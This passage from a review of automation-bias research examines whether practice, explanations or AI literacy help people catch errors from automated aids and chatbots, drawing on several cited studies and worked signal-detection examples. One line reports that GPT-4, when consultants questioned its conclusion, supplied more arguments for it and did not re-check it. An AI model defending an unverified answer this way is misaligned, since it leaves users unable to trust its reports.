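Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used the same method, but the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice instead of missing faults, and the pattern of results was reversed.

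| Failure met in practice | Monitoring while the aid was silent | Checking the aid's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | More than with a warning alone | No clear difference |
| Wrong diagnoses | No clear difference | More than with a warning alone |

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid has. That is feasible for an aid with two functions, but nobody could list every function of a chatbot that drafts letters, adds up tables and summarises reports.

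It is also unclear what students learned from the practice. Those who had experienced two missed alarms in ten knew what kind of failure to expect and roughly how often, while the others knew only that the aid could fail. Perhaps telling students "this aid misses about one fault in five" would have worked as well. Testing this would require a third group that is told this but practises with an aid that doesn't fail.

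### How long one bad experience lasts

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a larger sample, 88 students, and a newer version of the spacecraft task in which the aid also carried out the repair once the student had confirmed its diagnosis. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either five correct diagnoses over about half an hour or 20 over about two hours, before giving every student a wrong one.

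| Right diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single failure at the start appears to have cut commission errors by about three-quarters. Manzey and colleagues report a p-value below 0.03, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.05.

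Nearly all of the difference comes from the shorter session. After two hours, the group with no earlier failure had only one more person follow the wrong diagnosis than the other group. The numbers are too small to show whether the benefit lasted.

The evidence on checking is stronger. Over the whole two hours, students who had met the early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and this gap did not shrink significantly. Their trust in the aid, by contrast, fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly as the aid made more correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 successes to offset one failure.

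An employer who surveyed these students at the end of the session might have concluded that the lesson had worn off, even though they were still checking almost everything. But two hours is a very short time, and Manzey and colleagues point out that people in real jobs build up such habits over months and years.

### Looking without seeing

A user can look at the evidence against an answer and still miss it. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower.

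A companion experiment included 56 students, some of whom worked without an aid. Eighteen students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, 11 of them after looking at all the evidence against it. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on the readings that didn't fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it despite looking at some or all of these readings spent no longer on them than on any others.

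Practice that rewards people for opening a source could therefore lead them to check much more often but catch hardly any more errors. A trainer might get better results by asking users to describe the source's content before telling them whether the AI was right.

The Berlin students were also better equipped to catch errors than many chatbot users. They had learned to find faults without the aid, and in the companion experiment the readings always plainly contradicted a wrong diagnosis. They mostly needed a reason to look carefully, and seeing the aid fail gave them one. The Estonian pupils could not solve the puzzles, so they would probably have gained much less from seeing ChatGPT fail.

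### Explaining the mistake

Seeing an aid fail can also make people reject good advice. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), university students at first considered an automated aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they were told why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

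In signal detection terms, seeing errors seems to have made people more willing to reject the aid's advice, and the explanation seems to have made them more willing to accept it again. Both changes could happen without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. The explanation prevents needless rejections when the aid is good, but when the aid is poor, it brings back the over-reliance that seeing errors had corrected.

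Teachers of AI courses who show a famous AI mistake and then explain it may run the same risk. Someone who learns that a chatbot invented a court case because it predicts likely words may find the mistake less alarming without getting better at spotting the next invented case. Explanations don't always reassure people. The Estonian lesson also explained how ChatGPT produces its answers, and it left pupils more likely to reject correct ones.

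An explanation is more useful if it helps users predict which answers will be wrong. Users told that the aid confuses shadows with people would know to look again at pictures with shadows, but being told that its software is imperfect wouldn't help them choose which pictures to recheck.

### Choosing which mistakes to show

People who practise on randomly chosen answers may see too few mistakes to learn from. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and makes 100 errors, 84 of them in the 200 answers about long tables. A user who practises on 30 random answers will see roughly six about long tables, two or three of them wrong, and perhaps one error elsewhere. That might be enough to suggest the pattern, but the two or three wrong answers may also share something else, such as being about sales, and the user could easily learn to distrust sales figures instead.

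Mozannar and colleagues tried to solve this problem by selecting which examples people see. In their 2022 paper, *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, they assumed that people judge a new case by the most similar example they remember. They then used software to find a small set of examples that would lead such a person to rely on the AI when they should. In a test with questions about written passages, people who drew the right lesson from the examples did better, but only about half drew it. The researchers therefore added written descriptions to their later lessons.

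In their later experiment with road photos, the group that practised with feedback but got no descriptions scored about 3 points higher than people who got no lessons. If the margin of error was about the same as for the full lessons, that difference could be due to chance.

The French workshop used a related exercise, in which pupils predicted whether a prompt would work before they tried it. A specific prediction can turn out to be wrong, so checking it may teach people more than just watching the AI succeed or fail. But the workshop included so much else that its results can't show whether this exercise helped.

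### What people conclude from one mistake

The Berlin students seem to have distrusted only the function that had failed, which is not the usual finding. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust of one function of a system spread to others.

People often misjudge how a language model will do on one task from how it did on another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people to predict a model's performance on some questions after seeing how it did on others. When the stakes of a mistake were high, more capable models sometimes did worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people expected a model that succeeded on one task to succeed on another. Dreyfuss and Raux, in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people treat failure on a task that is easy for humans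 as a strong sign that the AI is bad in general.

That is a sensible way to judge a colleague, since someone who can't add up a short column of figures probably shouldn't prepare the accounts. But a language model may miscount the objects in a photo and still handle difficult algebra, so a user who sees it miscount may start to reject answers that are nearly always right. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that people can give too much weight to a particularly striking experience. A trainer who picks the funniest mistakes for a practice session is choosing the examples that users are most likely to overweight.

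The difference may lie in how clearly users can see the boundary between what the AI does well and what it does badly. Alarms and diagnoses were distinct on the spacecraft's screen, so students could tell which one had failed. A chatbot answers questions about law, arithmetic and medicine in the same box and in the same confident tone. If this is the reason, practice should work better when it shows users where a weakness stops as well as where it starts, for instance by following a photo in which the model miscounts objects with one in which it counts them correctly. But current models often fail on one version of a question and succeed on a nearly identical one, so there may be no boundary for users to learn.

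### When errors are rare

At work, most users will encounter far fewer errors than they do during practice. In the 2008 experiment, the aid failed about as often in the test (three of 14 faults) as it had during practice (two of ten), so students had been taught to expect roughly the right failure rate. Bahner and colleagues cite several studies in which people monitored an aid least carefully when it was highly and consistently reliable. Romeo and Conti describe the same paradox for AI, where greater accuracy can increase trust and so make automation bias more likely.

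A practice session needs an artificially high share of errors, because otherwise it may contain none. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, someone who practises on 20 ordinary answers has only an 18% chance of seeing at least one mistake. But a high share also teaches people to expect more errors than they will see at work.

Suppose a user practises on answers of which half are wrong, and ends up rejecting 77% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones (a d′ of 1.5). At work, only 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong. If the user goes on rejecting answers just as readily, they will catch about 15 of the 20 errors but also reject more than 220 right answers, which few people would tolerate for long.

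The user will probably learn to let more answers through. If d′ stays the same but the user needs more evidence before rejecting an answer, the false-alarm rate might drop to 4% and the hit rate to 40%. The user would then reject about 39 right answers instead of 220, but catch only eight errors. The user can still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before (d′ is still 1.5), but the share of errors caught has almost halved. Using the hit rate from the end of training to predict how many errors the user will catch on the job would therefore give an estimate nearly twice too high.

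A test of whether practice helps should therefore give at least some participants a realistic share of wrong answers. This makes the experiment long, because with 2% errors, each person has to judge 500 answers to get ten chances to catch one.

An employer could instead occasionally plant a known error in ordinary work and tell people afterwards whether they caught it. The 2008 experiment gives some reason to think this would help, because students who had only received a warning improved a lot after a single missed alarm during the test. The errors would continue after the course ended, so people would have less time to forget. But whenever staff missed a planted error, someone would have to remove it before it reached a customer or a patient.

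### Who marks the answers

Feedback only helps if whoever gives it knows which answers are wrong. In the spacecraft simulator, the researchers knew this because they had programmed every fault. People who prepare practice sessions with a strong AI model may have to rely on an answer key that contains mistakes.

Feedback could mislead users even when experts have prepared the material. If an expert's solution to a hard physics problem contains a mistake, an AI's correct answer will be marked wrong, and the user will learn to distrust a correct answer.

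Errors in the answer key become a bigger problem as the AI improves. Suppose that 2% of the key's entries are wrong. If the AI makes 20 mistakes in 100 answers, the key will mark about 22 answers wrong, and about 20 of them will be wrong. If the AI makes only two mistakes, the key will mark about four answers wrong, but half of them will be right. In the second case, a user who practises with the key gets as much training in rejecting right answers as in rejecting wrong ones.

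Many uses of AI have no answer key. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models also give advice on careers, relationships and ethical questions, which have no clear standard for a correct answer. Even a factual report may be partly right, so if a trainer marks the whole report "wrong", the user has to guess which sentence was wrong.

Trainers can avoid some of these problems by planting errors themselves. If they change one figure in a report that experts have checked, they know where the mistake is and can show it to the user afterwards. But people may then learn to spot the kind of mistake a trainer would invent, such as a figure that clashes with the rest of the page, while a model's own mistakes may be consistent with the surrounding text. Real mistakes from a current model, each confirmed by experts, would be better practice material, but they take more work to collect and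 may be out of date after the next update.

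## Whether people who know more about AI catch more errors

Some studies measure what people already know about AI and test whether those who know more handle its answers better. The results are mixed. AI-literate programmers took less advice from a coding assistant, especially when the advice was wrong. But among people solving logic problems with ChatGPT, those with higher AI literacy were worse at judging how well they had done. Neither result shows what a course would do, because the researchers did not assign people to learn about AI.

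People who know more about AI also tend to differ from others in education, experience and attitude, any of which could explain a difference in how many errors they catch. Suppose experienced employees catch 70% of AI errors and novices catch 40%, regardless of how much they know about AI. If 80 of the 100 employees who know the most about AI are experienced, and only 20 of the 100 who know less are, the first group catches 64% of errors and the second catches 46%. Teaching novices about AI would not close this 18-point gap, because it comes entirely from experience.

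Researchers can adjust for experience if they have measured it well, but not for differences they did not record. Causation can also run the other way, since someone who catches a chatbot inventing a source may then start reading about how chatbots work.

Many questionnaires also ask people to rate their own AI literacy, and the answers may partly measure confidence. A modest expert and a confident beginner can give themselves the same rating but may respond very differently to a wrong answer from AI. The Debrief's *Think Your Student Can Pass an AI Literacy Test?* reports that Monash University researchers who developed a test of generative AI skills found that students overestimated their ability. In the French workshop study, pupils' answers about AI barely correlated with how well they did with a chatbot.

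### Programmers and columns that did not exist

Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, studied what programmers do with faulty AI code. The journal *Business & Information Systems Engineering* (BISE) accepted their plan in January 2025, according to BISE's *Registered Reports*. BISE accepts such plans before researchers collect data, which makes it harder for them to choose hypotheses that fit the results.

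The plan, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, sets out three Python programming tasks. For each one, participants wrote code, saw a version by the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, and could then revise their own. Afterwards they learned how many automated tests each version had passed. One group got good code from Copilot every time, while the other got faulty code in the second task. The faulty code referred to columns that were not in the data, because Copilot could read the participant's code but not the data file and had guessed the column names.

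The researchers wanted to know whether people would show correspondence bias, the tendency to explain behavior by someone's character or ability and overlook the situation. Here, that would mean concluding that Copilot is a bad programmer when its advice was bad because it had not seen the file. The researchers expected AI-literate people to take less of the bad advice, understand why it was bad, and accept good advice more readily than others in the third task.

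*Imperfections of Machine Learning* (Leffrang, 2025) reports that among 542 participants, those with high AI literacy were less likely to follow advice, especially bad advice. They also followed less good advice, so Leffrang and colleagues call their mistrust both beneficial and detrimental.

The effects look small. OwnYourAI's *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, a consultancy's summary of the published article, reports that advice-taking was 3.5% lower for each additional standard deviation of AI literacy, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. Receiving bad code reduced advice-taking by 5.6% in the same task and by 9.4% in the next, when the code was good again. The summary also says AI-literate programmers adjusted their trust more flexibly in later tasks, but gives no figure for this.

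OwnYourAI reports that programmers with higher AI literacy more often attributed the AI's errors to missing context, such as the AI not knowing the variable names. Those with lower literacy more often blamed the model or could not explain the error. However, the study plan put these questions at the end, after participants had seen Copilot's test results, and explaining a mistake that has already been pointed out is easier than noticing it.

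How much advice people take also doesn't show whether they caught an error. The researchers planned to measure how far the final code had moved from the participant's first version, as a share of the distance between that version and Copilot's. If 40 edits separated the two versions and the participant made 10, the score would be 0.25. In the plan's example of bad advice, Copilot's code matches the good version except for three extra column names. A programmer who copied it and deleted those names would have caught the error but would count as taking nearly all the advice. A programmer who ignored Copilot and kept a broken program would count as resisting the advice.

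So the experiment gives no hit rate, false-alarm rate or d′. The larger difference for bad advice is still encouraging, because programmers who were only warier in general should have discounted good and bad advice about equally.

### More literate, and further off about one's own score

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems with help from ChatGPT. The problems came from the LSAT, the law school test that Bo and colleagues also used. Participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately, and those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and less precise. A second study with 452 people replicated the findings.

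Normally, people who do badly on such problems overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. It disappeared among people using AI.

The link with literacy may be weak. In a sample of 246, a correlation of about 0.13 would be statistically significant but would account for less than 2% of the variation between people. Fernandes and colleagues also measured literacy with a self-rating scale. Generally confident people may rate both their knowledge of AI and their test score highly, which would produce the correlation even if knowledge of AI had no effect on judgement.

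These studies did not measure how often people rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers, but overestimation gives a hint. If a person believes that 17 answers are right when only 13 are, and that total matches their judgment of each answer, they are treating at least four wrong answers as right. Some of those mistakes may be the person's own rather than ChatGPT's.

Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* warns that people lose more than they realise by stopping after one prompt. But a second prompt does not necessarily check the first answer. When the BCG consultants questioned GPT-4's conclusion, it gave them more arguments for it.

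### Doctors, the public and army cadets

An earlier study suggested that knowledge of AI makes people rely on it less. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short texts, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. The recommendations did not significantly improve their choices. According to the programmers' study plan, clinicians who said they were unfamiliar with AI were seven times more likely to choose what the system recommended. That figure measures agreement with the system, so it does not show whether clinicians familiar with AI were rejecting right or wrong recommendations.

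In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. People with the least AI background were slightly inclined to reject an algorithm's advice, those with a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. In Leffrang's study of 115 people, those with low or high statistical literacy took more advice than those in between. The two studies used different measures and tasks, but they at least show that a little more knowledge need not change everyone's reliance on advice in the same direction.

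Horowitz and Kahn's index mostly measured exposure to AI. Familiarity and experience made up four-fifths of it, and only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. The results for the highest scorers are therefore weak evidence about people who really understand AI.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, which teaches all its students about AI. It compared the cadets with people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

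| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 702 | 236 |
| AI background (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Practice rounds right | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer after human advice | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row covers the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. It adjusts for AI background, beliefs about AI, practice score, age and sex. After these adjustments, the cadets' over-reliance was less than half the public's.

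The cadets seem to have been surer of their own judgement in general, which is a more likely reason than lessons about AI. They also changed their answers about half as often as the public when the advice came from a human analyst. They had reason to be confident, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public did about as well as guessing. Adjusting for scores in five practice rounds can remove only part of a difference in skill. AI background also did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers adjusted for which group people belonged to. However, they tested for a straight-line relationship, so they could have missed a curve like the earlier one.

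Kahn and colleagues also report that the public rejected right advice in 45.1% of rounds and the cadets in 44.4%, but these figures can't serve as false-alarm rates, so they don't show that the cadets were better at telling right advice from wrong. The percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those rounds. As a share of the rounds with right advice, the rejection rate would be about 90%, which is hard to believe unless it includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

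The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when they were told its testing and training were still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, but it could not help anyone catch errors in this experiment because the researchers had made the description unrelated to whether the advice was right.

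The public also answered the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had become familiar with chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the aircraft task had not changed, but they acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference.

### Counting errors at work

An employer who compares trained and untrained staff faces the same problems, usually with worse data. Trained staff may use AI for harder work, where it makes more mistakes, so they could report more errors while catching a smaller share of them. Suppose trained staff report 60 AI errors in 1,000 answers and untrained staff report 40 in another 1,000. If the trained group's answers contained 100 errors and the untrained group's contained 50, the trained staff caught 60% of errors and the untrained staff caught 80%.

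We can't tell from a log of reported errors whether people who know more about AI catch more errors, because the log leaves out the errors that everyone missed. To find those, experts would have to recheck a random sample of the answers that each group accepted. They would also have to recheck rejected answers, since some answers logged as errors may have been right.

If managers send the people who make the most mistakes to the course, training could look harmful even when every mistake is counted correctly. If more people apply than there are places, the employer can assign places by lottery and compare the applicants who got one with those who did not.

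### Where this fits the experiments, and where it clashes

Estonian pupils who read about ChatGPT's flaws rejected more of its right answers, and AI-literate programmers likewise accepted less of the good advice they were given. Knowing about AI seems to go with some general wariness, whether people learned about it in four minutes or over several years. But the programmers were wariest of bad code, while the pupils were not clearly better at rejecting wrong answers. Checking a column name against the data is much easier than finding the flaw in a logic puzzle, so this difference may be due more to the task than to how much people knew.

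By contrast, the programmers' study plan cites an experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read instructions about AI handed over a larger share of decisions to it, by 14.1 percentage points. The AI in that experiment improved people's results on average, so relying on it more may have been wise. If AI knowledge helps people judge when a system is useful, it could raise reliance on a good system and lower it on a bad one. A study that used only one kind of system would then detect only one of these changes.

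The results on self-assessment fit BCG's conjecture that its lesson made consultants overconfident. They also fit the later finding that consultants who had trained with ChatGPT and used it for an afternoon were no better at predicting its failures. They seem to conflict with the finding that programmers took less advice the more they knew. Both can be true if AI-literate people are confident mainly in themselves. A programmer who trusts her own code will ignore Copilot more often, catch some of its errors that way, and still overrate the result. To test this explanation, researchers would have to ask people separately how sure they are of their own answer and of the AI's, and record which one they keep.
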